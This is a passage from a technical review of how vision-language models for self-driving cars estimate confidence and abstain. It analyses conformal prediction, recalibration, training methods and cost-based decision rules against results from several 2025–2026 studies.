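The separate test set is necessary because the search favors a threshold that happened to have few errors on the calibration set. Whitehead and colleagues set aside 22,000 questions for choosing thresholds and 106,000 for testing, and found only small differences in risk between the two sets for the model they checked. But their table of coverage at fixed error rates is slightly optimistic because it uses the best threshold for the test questions.

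Driving tests are often far smaller. If model B's 60 accepted answers contain six errors, its true error rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below a limit of 1%, a developer would need about 300 accepted answers with no errors, and more if many of the questions came from the same scenes.

### Gathering evidence before abstaining

Strict limits also make models withhold many right answers. Srinivasan and colleagues tested BLIP2 on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday images that require outside knowledge. With a 10% limit, the model answered only 4% of the questions and abstained on 94% of those it would have got right. Their algorithm, ReCoVERR, is designed to recover some of these answers by asking the VLM further questions about the image.

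One example asks which flag's colors match those on a bus. The VLM answers "U.K." with a confidence of only 0.53, below the threshold. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement. An object detector and a captioning model supply some initial facts about the image.
2. Another language model writes ten related questions, such as what color the bus is, and the VLM answers them.
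3. The program keeps only answers with a confidence of at least 1 − r, or 0.90 for a 10% limit. The VLM says that the bus is yellow and blue with a confidence of 0.93, so this answer stays.
4. The program checks whether each remaining answer is relevant. A language model estimates how probable the original statement is if the new answer is true and if it is false, and the two estimates must differ by at least 0.2.
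5. If all the relevant evidence together makes the original statement at least 90% probable, the system gives the original answer. Otherwise it asks more questions, for up to ten rounds, and then abstains.

The bus's yellow and blue don't match the U.K. flag, so the system rightly abstained. The table compares ReCoVERR with a threshold alone for two of the three VLMs on A-OKVQA.

| Model | Error allowed | Threshold alone: coverage | Threshold alone: error | ReCoVERR: coverage | ReCoVERR: error |
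|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 45.4% | 11.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% | 16.5% | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 14.3% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 24.1% | 14.9% | 47.3% | 21.7% |

ReCoVERR raised coverage in all four cases but exceeded the error limit in three. For BLIP2 at the 10% limit, lowering the threshold would have had nearly the same effect without any extra questions. With the looser 20% limit, the threshold alone gave 24.1% coverage and 14.9% error, almost the same as ReCoVERR gave at the 10% limit.

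The gain for LLaVA-1.5 at the 10% limit seems real. Its two results with a threshold alone suggest an error rate of roughly 13% to 15% at 45% coverage, compared with 11.3% for ReCoVERR. At the 20% limit, however, about a third of the answers that ReCoVERR added were wrong. The overall error rate stayed within the limit only because it was below 20% with the threshold alone.

A moving car could rarely wait for this process, which can require 100 extra answers from the VLM. The evidence also all comes from one image, so more questions can't reveal a traffic light behind a truck. *SafeVantage* (2026) describes a robot that gathers new views instead. It moves within a limit on actions and distance, then answers "yes" or "no", or abstains.

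### The same threshold with fewer frames

A threshold chosen under one set of conditions may not work under another. Ortiz (2026) tested this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and 300 questions from NExT-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about short everyday videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video and output its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

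| Threshold | Coverage | Error among answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.63 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 263 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 189 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

Coverage falls in large steps because the model mostly stated a few round numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.9, although Ortiz describes the trade-off as smooth. A developer who wanted 75% coverage could not get it from this score. The 1.9% error rate comes from one wrong answer out of 52, so the true rate could be as high as 10%.

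Ortiz then gave the model only six frames per video and kept the threshold at 0.71. Coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate among the answers barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. Without a threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. The median stated confidence was 0.9 in both conditions, and the mean fell from 0.832 to 0.804. The mean probability of the top option, measured with a separate prompt that asked only for a letter, rose slightly from 0.870 to 0.876.

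The results don't fully support Ortiz's conclusion that the model doesn't recognize when it lacks evidence. Ortiz bases this on confidence falling far less than the number of frames, but acknowledges that a third of the frames may hold much more than a third of the relevant information. Accuracy without a threshold fell by only about four points, so six frames were still enough for most of the questions the model could answer, and a fall of about three points in mean confidence was reasonable. The threshold also limited the error rate, as it was meant to.

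Two other results from the study are better evidence for the concern. When the model saw only frames from the first half of each video, its accuracy with the letter prompt fell by five points, but the mean probability of its top option fell by only one. Also, although the average was stable, results differed by kind of question. For questions about what is in the video, coverage at the 0.71 threshold stayed at 81% when the frames were cut to six, but the error rate rose from 7% to 14%. For questions about causes and the order of events, coverage fell sharply and the remaining answers were more accurate. Each group had only 100 questions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

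Fauzan and Surya's fog tests showed that a threshold can fail much worse when almost all the evidence is gone. Ortiz recommends monitoring the input directly, for example by counting frames, because the abstention rate may change too little to reveal a problem.

### Building a set of answers

When a system abstains, it also throws away useful information. Suppose a model gives a traffic light a probability of 0.55 of being red, 0.25 of being green, 0.19 of being off and 0.01 of being yellow. With a threshold of 0.80, the system abstains, and the planner never learns that yellow was very unlikely. Conformal prediction would return a set of possible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction:

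1. Choose an error target α, here 10%, and collect n calibration questions with known answers. In this example, there are 99 questions about traffic lights.
2. Give each question a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. If the light was red and the model gave red 0.70, the score is 0.30. A confident error has a score near 1.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.90, so the developer takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
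4. For a new question, keep every option whose score would be at most 0.80. This means every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

For the light above, the set contains red and green. "Off" just misses the cutoff.

The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct option. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

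In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer. Calling this the "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with the share of questions that a system answers, which is also called coverage.

A poor model can reach the target inclusion rate only with large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but the sets would be useless. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) reports that four VLMs reached the target in every configuration, but it questions how informative the resulting sets and ranges were. Before calibration, ranges taken from repeated answers contained the measured value only 17% to 47% of the time, against a target of 90%.

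Conformal prediction can also put a range around a numeric answer, using the size of the error as the score. If the 90th smallest error on 99 distance questions is 6 meters, an answer that a pedestrian is 20 meters away becomes a range from 14 to 26 meters. A planner could then brake as if the pedestrian were 14 meters away.

A stricter error target requires more calibration questions. A 1% target requires at least 99, because with fewer the method has to keep every option. The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 questions, the true inclusion rate could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 questions, which usually gives a rate between 88% and 92%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested split conformal prediction on predicted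 vehicle paths from nuScenes with 1,000 random calibration sets. The average inclusion rate met the 90% target, but only 55% of the calibrations did.

### How a planner could use the set

A set that contains several answers can still be useful, because they may all require the same action. If the set contains only red and yellow, the car should prepare to stop. If it contains red and green, the planner can slow the car enough that it can still stop, then query the model again when the car is closer. If it contains every option, it rules nothing out, and the planner should act as if the model had abstained.

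Robotics researchers have used sets similarly in KnowNo, a method cited in *SafeVantage* that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's planner should ask for help. A car approaching a junction usually has no time to ask a person, so it would more often slow down or use another sensor. A fixed error target also treats all questions alike, so *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a learned policy for when to abstain.

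A planner should not treat a set containing only "green" as 90% certain, even if 90% of all sets include the right answer. Suppose 20 of 100 sets contain every option and the other 80 contain one answer each. The 20 full sets always include the right answer, so only 70 of the 80 single answers, or 87.5%, have to be right for the overall rate to reach 90%. The error rate among sets containing only "green" could be higher than the remaining 12.5%, so a developer has to measure it separately before letting a car act on such a set.

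### Where the guarantee breaks down

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. This holds when they are all drawn at random from the same collection of scenes, but not when a model is calibrated in sunshine and used in fog. If the calibration scenes contain no hidden traffic lights, a model that confidently guesses "green" when a truck blocks the light will produce a set with only that answer, which may well be wrong.

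Even a change of maneuver can break exchangeability. In *A Unified Perspective*, 90% of path predictions had errors of at most 20.2 meters on straight roads and at most 29.7 meters in turns. A 20.2-meter range calibrated on straight driving would therefore include the true endpoint in fewer than 90% of turns.

Successive questions from one drive also depend on each other. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which uses a VLM to check a robot's actions, deals with this by calibrating on whole sequences instead of single calls. A driving version could score each calibration drive by its worst answer. The target would then apply to whole drives, but the developer would need many separate drives and the sets would be larger.

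Even with perfect exchangeability, only the average inclusion rate is guaranteed, and like an average calibration score, it can hide a dangerous group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always include the right answer for 90% of cases and never for the other 10%, so the inclusion rate is exactly 90%. Calibrating each group separately is one remedy, but it requires enough examples of every group. No method can guarantee the rate for every input without further assumptions.

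*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in the CARLA simulator. The researchers drew the car's planned path on the front-camera image and asked two VLMs whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The system raised an alarm whenever the conformal set included "unsafe", and was meant to flag 90% of unsafe paths.

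The method leaves the VLM unmodified and adds a simple classifier that uses the VLM's internal state to estimate the probability that the path is unsafe. It then calibrates the "safe" and "unsafe" labels separately and gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one, so the cutoff changes from scene to scene. The table shows results on 15,321 frames from scenarios that were absent from the calibration data.

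| Rule | Qwen3-VL-8B: unsafe paths flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false alarms on safe paths | Cosmos-Reason2-8B: unsafe paths flagged | Cosmos-Reason2-8B: false alarms on safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The VLM's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Adapted to the scene, one calibration for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Same cutoffs in every scene, separate calibration for each label | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
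| Adapted to the scene, separate calibration for each label | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

With one calibration for both labels, the system missed about 30% of the unsafe paths. Only 16% of the frames were unsafe, so a method that controls the average error rate can still make many errors on them. Separate calibration with fixed cutoffs should have flagged 90% of the unsafe paths if the test scenes had been exchangeable with the calibration scenes. It flagged only 77.5% and 80.5%, which shows how far detection can fall below the guaranteed rate in new scenarios.

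The full method came close to the target but raised many false alarms. With Qwen, about three in four alarms were for safe paths. Ordinary driving has far fewer imminent collisions than these scenarios, so an even larger share of alarms would be false there. Marques and colleagues suggest a separate response when the set contains both labels, as it did for 38% of Qwen's frames. A car might slow down then, and brake hard only when the set contains "unsafe" alone.

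The VLMs' own token probabilities were almost useless for this task. When the system used them instead of the classifier's estimate, it flagged over 99% of unsafe paths, but also at least 95.6% of safe ones. The good results are also uncertain, because they were sensitive to the method's settings and all the data came from 30 scenarios, each with many similar frames.

### Adding signals from the planner

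A driving system has information about a scene's difficulty that the VLM lacks. *Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA*, which appears on the ICML website, uses the planner's uncertainty and the stability of its planned path over time as signals. A path that keeps changing may indicate a difficult scene even when the VLM is confident.

The version that worked best uses the signals to help find the calibration questions most similar to the new one, and gives their scores more weight when setting the cutoff. Suppose the planned path keeps shifting as the car approaches the traffic light, and the model often gave the correct option a low probability in similar calibration scenes. The cutoff score might rise from 0.80 to 0.92. The system would then keep every option with a probability of at least 0.08, so the set would grow from red and green to red, green and off.

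The study tested six VLMs on 16,655 question-answer pairs from WaymoQA. Its main measure was the worst-slab inclusion rate, which *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) defines as the lowest inclusion rate in any band of the data that contains a fixed minimum share of the cases. In this study, the bands group questions by the VLM's uncertainty. For example, a tester could sort the questions by uncertainty, check every band that holds at least a tenth of them, and report the lowest inclusion rate. Some band will fall below the target by chance, so for a fair comparison the tester would choose the worst band using one part of the data and measure its inclusion rate on another.

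The planner signals improved this worst-case rate for all six VLMs and raised the average inclusion rate of the worst-served groups, with an increase in set size described in the abstract as modest. Only the abstract is publicly available, and it includes no inclusion rates or set sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the worst group came close to the target or whether the sets were small enough for a planner to use.

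The planner's signals are most useful when the planner and the VLM make different mistakes. If both miss the same pedestrian, the planned path may remain stable, and the method would not enlarge the set.

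## Recalibration and training to abstain

Thresholds and conformal sets use a model's confidence scores as they are, but a developer can also try to correct them. After training, a simple formula fitted on a few hundred questions with known answers can raise or lower the scores. The formula can't identify which answers deserve more confidence than others, or detect when the images lack the evidence needed to answer. Those tasks usually require further training or an extra classifier that takes the model's internal state as input.

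### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of a fixed set of options. A model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, and temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i and pᵢ is its corrected probability. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. The developer tries different values of T on held-out questions and keeps the one with the lowest logarithmic score.

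In the earlier traffic-light example, the model gave red 0.75, yellow 0.06 and green 0.19. Setting T to 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of each probability and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28. Red is still the top answer, so the model's accuracy can't change.

Platt scaling needs only one confidence per answer, so it also works on stated confidence. It fits two numbers, a and b:

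p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))), where s = ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the original confidence, s is its log-odds and p is the corrected confidence. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to cap it, for example at 99%.

Model B from the scoring examples was right on 90% of its answers at 0.95 confidence and 40% of those at 0.85. The log-odds of these confidences are 2.94 and 1.73. With a = 2.15 and b = −4.14, Platt scaling turns 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.85 into 0.40, so ECE on those questions falls from 0.21 to 0. The fit is exact because Platt scaling has two parameters and there are only two groups to fit. An exact fit would be rare with real data.

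On yes/no questions, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. It can lower a confidence of 0.85 toward 0.50 but not below that, so temperature scaling could not fully correct model B.

As long as a is positive, both methods apply a single increasing function to every yes/no answer, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. Model A's AUROC would remain at 0.5, because any such formula would replace its constant 0.70 with another constant. With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the order slightly. A question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 initially ranks above one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, but at T = 2 their top probabilities become 0.44 and 0.47, which reverses the order. This side effect may make the ranking better or worse.

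Rescaling could still help the driving models that Mammen and colleagues tested, because all 20 Brier scores were worse than a constant confidence would have produced. Platt scaling can output that constant by setting its slope a to 0. With enough labeled questions of the same kind, it should therefore remove most of the gap, but it would not make the confidence useful for finding errors.

Temperature scaling helps more on some tasks than on others. *Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the combined answers of several VLMs. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.117 on yes/no questions about medical scans, but only from 0.270 to 0.268 on school science questions. Dirichlet calibration, which fits more parameters, reduced ECE on the medical questions to 0.041. The researchers could not use it on the science questions because it needs the probability of every option. Neither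 dataset contains road scenes.

### Why a clear-weather correction can fail in fog

Suppose a model's yes/no answers at 0.95 confidence are right 81% of the time on clear days. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 corrects this by turning 0.95 into 0.81. In fog, the model still gives 0.95 but is right only half the time. Temperature scaling still returns 0.81, because its only input is the model's confidence.

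The fog experiments by Fauzan and Surya suggest that this would happen with real models. A correction fitted on their clear photographs would lower Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence by about one percentage point and would not account for the 44-point gap at a visibility of 7.8 meters.

A single correction fitted on mixed weather still leaves confidence miscalibrated in each condition. If half of the answers with 0.95 confidence came from clear days and half from fog, the best single replacement would be about 0.65, which is too low on clear days and too high in fog. A developer could fit a separate correction for each range of visibility, but this requires labeled foggy scenes and a way for the car to measure visibility as it drives. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC was 0.53, so even a perfect correction would give almost every answer the same low confidence.

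### Training a model to state its confidence

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a VLM to state two confidences, one in its description of the image and one in its reasoning. A single number can't show which of the two is in doubt. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

Φ = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

If the visual confidence v is 0.9 and the reasoning confidence r is 0.3, Φ is 0.45. An ordinary average would be 0.60, so this formula gives more weight to the lower score.

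The training uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

- **Accuracy:** 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Overall calibration:** −(Φ − y)², where y is 1 or 0 for right or wrong. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.
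- **Visual calibration:** −(v − S)², where S is an automatic estimate of how well the image supports the description.

The method needs S because the training data doesn't label each description as correct or incorrect. To calculate S, a program masks 80% of the image and measures how much the model's token probabilities change. It also measures the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. S is high when masking changes the probabilities a lot and the entropy is low. The program then rescales S relative to the other answers in the same training batch, so S measures a description's relative support, not the probability that it is correct. The method also increases the penalty on poorly supported words in descriptions that led to below-average rewards.

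Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on 13 benchmarks. Most cover mathematics and diagrams, and none consists of road scenes. For Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy rose from 61% to 76%, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. The paper's text gives a starting ECE of 0.204, but the published benchmark results average 0.401. The researchers also reproduced existing methods, and the strongest on each benchmark averaged an ECE of 0.171.

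Asking for two confidences instead of one barely improved calibration by itself. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, an earlier training method with a single confidence had an ECE of 0.167, and splitting the confidence lowered it only to 0.164. Adding the visual term reduced it to 0.121, and the extra penalty reduced it further to 0.098.

The researchers also removed the images from one mathematics benchmark. The original 4B model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%, while the trained model's fell from 83% to 22%. A driving system needs this kind of drop, but it is much easier to detect that an image is missing than that a truck is blocking a traffic light. Improvement was also uneven on less familiar material. The 8B model still had an ECE of 0.220 on MMMU-Pro's college-level questions, and ECE did not improve at all on A-OKVQA's everyday photographs. A carmaker would have to repeat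 the test, and probably the training, on road questions.

### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

A model with a low ECE could still be stating a confidence that is typical for the kind of question and depends little on what it has just written. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* uses three kinds of experiment to test for this in Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the answer fixed but replaced the model's image description or reasoning with another version. They also tried replacing the answer. In another experiment, they stopped the model from attending to its own reasoning when it produced its confidence. They also compared the model's confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". In the 4B model, confidence changed by at most two percentage points at 79% of these phrases before calibration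 training and at 49% after it. Neither version became consistently less confident after expressing doubt.

Two scores summarize the replacement and hiding experiments. TGS-self is the average confidence with the model's own reasoning visible minus the average with it hidden. TGS-pair is the average confidence after a correct text minus the average after the same text with one error inserted, such as a wrong count or a faulty calculation. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B over ten benchmarks.

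| Measure | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.084 | 0.065 |

Before training, an inserted error lowered confidence by only 8.4 percentage points on average. After training, the drop was 6.5 points, even though the model looked far better calibrated. The ECE and AUROC values come from VL-Calibration's own evaluation. In a separate comparison, the paper reports an ECE of 0.275 for the untrained model, so the improvement in ECE may be smaller than the table suggests.

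TGS-pair is the strongest evidence that confidence depends little on the reasoning. However, a separate model that compared the two texts found the inserted error in only 72% to 76% of cases, so some errors were probably too subtle to justify a large drop in confidence. The replacement experiment is weaker evidence because the new descriptions and reasoning were supposed to be correct and support the same answer, so confidence should not have dropped anyway.

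The negative TGS-self is also ambiguous. Suppose a model, with its reasoning available, becomes 20 points more confident in right answers and 20 points less confident in wrong ones. This would be ideal, but TGS-self would be 0 if there were as many right answers as wrong ones. Reporting the score separately for right and wrong answers would resolve this ambiguity.

The study has no road scenes, but it includes GQA, a set of questions about real-world pictures. On GQA, calibration training reduced the 8B model's ECE from 0.338 to 0.246, while AUROC went from 0.610 to 0.600. The training brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy but didn't improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A rescaling formula would have had a similar effect.

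### When a model detects a missing answer but gives one anyway

A model may contain information about whether a question is answerable but not use it in its reply. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests this with VAD-R, a set of 1,852 questions about unedited everyday photographs. Half of the questions can't be answered from the picture, and the researchers removed those whose wording gave this away.

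Eight open models abstained on only 11% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt just asked for an answer. When it asked whether the question was answerable, they correctly said no for 78%. The same change in prompt raised the rate for three closed models from 16% to 95%. However, with this check, the open models also wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the closed models rejected 32%.

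He and Chen then averaged Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal states separately for answerable and unanswerable training questions, and drew a line between the two averages. The position of a new question along such a line separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the model was answering directly.

Their method, Rep2Act, turns this information into a decision before the model writes its reply:

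1. A small classifier reads the internal state from selected layers and estimates the probability that the question is answerable.
2. The model gives its own probabilities for two tokens, A for "answer" and U for "unanswerable".
3. The program averages the two estimates. If the classifier gives "answerable" 0.30 and the token probabilities give it 0.60, the average is 0.45.
4. Below 0.50, the program inserts U. Otherwise it inserts A. The model then writes its reasoning and reply after that token.

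Training applies a penalty unless the correct token's logit exceeds the other token's by a set margin. It applies a second penalty unless the correct reasoning and reply are clearly more probable after the correct token than after the wrong one. The second penalty is meant to stop the model from choosing U and then answering anyway.

On the 300 test questions, the 3B model's rate of correctly choosing whether to answer or abstain rose from 57% to 86%, and the 7B version's rose from 59% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same decision format brought the 3B model to 77%, so about two-thirds of its gain didn't require the special penalties. Accuracy on three ordinary image-question benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point.

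The gains mostly disappeared on unfamiliar test sets. The 3B model improved from 53% to 57% on TUBench and from 51% to 55% on UNK-VQA, two other collections of unanswerable questions. Most of what Rep2Act learned seems specific to the kinds of missing evidence in VAD-R. He and Chen did not test it on road scenes. The fine-tuning on DriveAnswer did use road scenes, but its test questions were of the same kinds as its training questions, so it may also transfer poorly to other kinds.

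Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, found a similar gap with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In one version of a pair, the model can see how the event ends. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable outcome, or the question itself can't be answered. The main score is:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention rate when unanswerable − abstention rate when answerable)

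The table shows results for five of the 16 models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that tells the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 0. The accuracy is for the answerable versions.

| Model | Abstains when unanswerable | Abstains when answerable | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
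| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score with the ordinary prompt, at 0.292. The instruction helped the large models a great deal and added little unnecessary abstention. It helped the two small models, which are closer to what a car could run, much less. In an initial evaluation with the ordinary prompt, no model abstained on more than 24% of the hidden-outcome videos, which are the nearest equivalent to a truck blocking the view of a traffic light.

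Pramono and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B. A classifier trained on one kind of missing evidence could often recognize another, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91. These values are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each test. The classifiers did about as well on questions the model had wrongly answered. Some classifiers trained on impossible questions about complete videos also recognized hidden outcomes, so they can't all have relied on detecting a wall.

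To test whether this information affects the reply, the researchers added the average difference between unanswerable and answerable cases to the model's internal state. This raised abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 54% with the "I don't know" instruction, but only from 0% to 1% without it. They conclude that the ordinary prompt blocks the information from reaching the output in this model. The block was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, so it isn't a general explanation. Adding the same difference for every question would also be a poor remedy, because it made the model refuse questions it should have answered.

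Both studies suggest that a developer who can access a model's internal state should try a small classifier before retraining the whole model. On VAD-R with the 7B model, an earlier method that leaves the VLM frozen classified 87.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for Rep2Act. The videos in *TRAPSBench* are not road scenes, but Marques and colleagues used a similar classifier in simulated driving. It detected far more unsafe paths than the VLM's own answers did, though it also raised many false alarms.

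### Combining several models

Pandey and colleagues try to improve calibration by having several models debate an answer. Their system, AlignVQA, works as follows:

1. Four small VLMs with different prompts each answer the question. Their confidence is the geometric mean of their token probabilities.
2. GPT-3.5 groups answers that have the same meaning.
3. Each member of a second group of models receives one of these answers to defend. Popular answers have a higher chance of selection.
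4. These models write arguments, rate one another's arguments, and check the facts behind them.
5. Each one reads an argument for its answer and one against it, then gives a final answer. The majority wins, and the confidence is the average among the models that chose the winning answer.

The number of calls depends on the size of the second group. If that group has four models, the system needs four calls for the first answers, at least one for grouping, and at least 12 for arguing, rating and revising. That is at least 17 calls per question, not counting the fact checks. Some calls can run in parallel, but each stage must wait for the previous one, so the method is poorly suited to a moving car.

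The benefit is also less clear than the main comparison suggests. On the medical questions, the debate had an ECE of 0.146, compared with 0.375 for Gemma 3 4B alone. But Phi-4-multimodal, another member of the team, had a lower ECE by itself (0.134), and Qwen2.5-VL-3B was more accurate than the debate (69.0% versus 65.7%).

The researchers obtained better results by fine-tuning the first four models with a loss function called AlignCal:

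Loss = p_y × (1 − p_max) + (1 − p_y) × p_max

Here p_y is the probability of the correct option and p_max is that of the model's top option. Training adds AlignCal to focal loss, a standard loss that gives more weight to difficult examples. On the science questions, fine-tuning reduced Gemma's ECE to 0.058 with a single model call, close to the 0.055 reached by the full debate among fine-tuned models. On the medical questions, the debate had a lower ECE with focal loss alone (0.073) than with AlignCal added (0.098).

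AlignCal approximates the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which isn't a strictly proper score. For answers that are right 70% of the time, that difference is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.70 but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. Minimizing it alone could therefore make a model overconfident, so any good results may depend on the focal loss used with it.

Pandey and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a use for calibrated answers, but they tested AlignVQA only on the science and medical questions. For a car, it might be more practical to run several models offline and train a single model on their combined confidence, as Yao and colleagues did with repeated proposals from a language model. The developer would still have to check the new model's calibration on road scenes, because it could learn the original models' mistakes along with their answers. Any change to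 how a model answers requires the same check. Visual Evidence Augmentation, for example, made Alpamayo more accurate on DrivingVQA but worsened its calibration.

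## What miscalibration does to a vehicle that uses the answers

Some miscalibration will remain even after correction and further training. How much harm it does depends on how the vehicle uses the answers, how serious a mistake would be, and how good the fallback is.

### Three uses and the cars on the road

When a model explains the road to someone in the car, a confident error misleads that person but doesn't directly change how the car drives. The error can still be dangerous if the person is a driver supervising an assistance system. A driver who is wrongly told that the car has detected a cyclist may wait too long to brake.

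When a model advises a planner, its errors affect the car's motion only through the planner. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a VLM occasionally sets the desired speed and following distance for a conventional controller. If the VLM wrongly reports a clear road, the car may go too fast, but other parts of the system can still brake for an obstacle that their sensors detect.

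A VLA produces the driving action itself, so there may be no separate answer to discard, but a supervising program can replace the action. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the supervisor switches to a more cautious controller if the VLA's path breaks either of two rules. That controller cuts speed by 40%, keeps a following distance of 5 meters and makes no automatic lane changes. The benchmark never triggered either rule, so the results don't show whether the switch works.

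Carmakers have announced cars with such models, but there is little public evidence that many drivers already rely on them. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported in January that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first car to use Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of VLAs. The car would offer Level 2 assistance, which requires the driver to supervise at all times. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that early users in some California cities will get Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro in December 2026, but a launch under that name doesn't establish that a VLA drives the car.

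Suppliers' numbers need similar care. The press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) mentions more than 250,000 production cars, but that figure counts cars with the company's driving systems, not cars that run the 40-billion-parameter model. Walford reports that Stellantis and Wayve demonstrated supervised hands-free driving in October, but in development prototypes.

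The model in a car may also be much smaller than the published one. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, developers can distill Alpamayo 2 Super into compressed versions for vehicles. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and developers need to test the small model's confidence separately.

### When a car should act on an answer

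A car that receives a doubtful answer can act on it or use a fallback, such as slowing down, checking another sensor or asking the driver. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and F the cost of the fallback. If acting on a right answer costs nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × E. The car should act only if this is less than F:

(1 − p) × E < F, which means p > 1 − F / E

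Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be in any unit. If the fallback costs 2 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 0.98. The table shows what happens when a car applies this threshold to the confidence a model gives.

| Confidence | Share of answers that are right | What the car does | Average cost per answer | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | Acts | 1 | 1 |
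| 0.99 | 90% | Acts | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 99.5% | Falls back | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 60% | Falls back | 2 | 2 |

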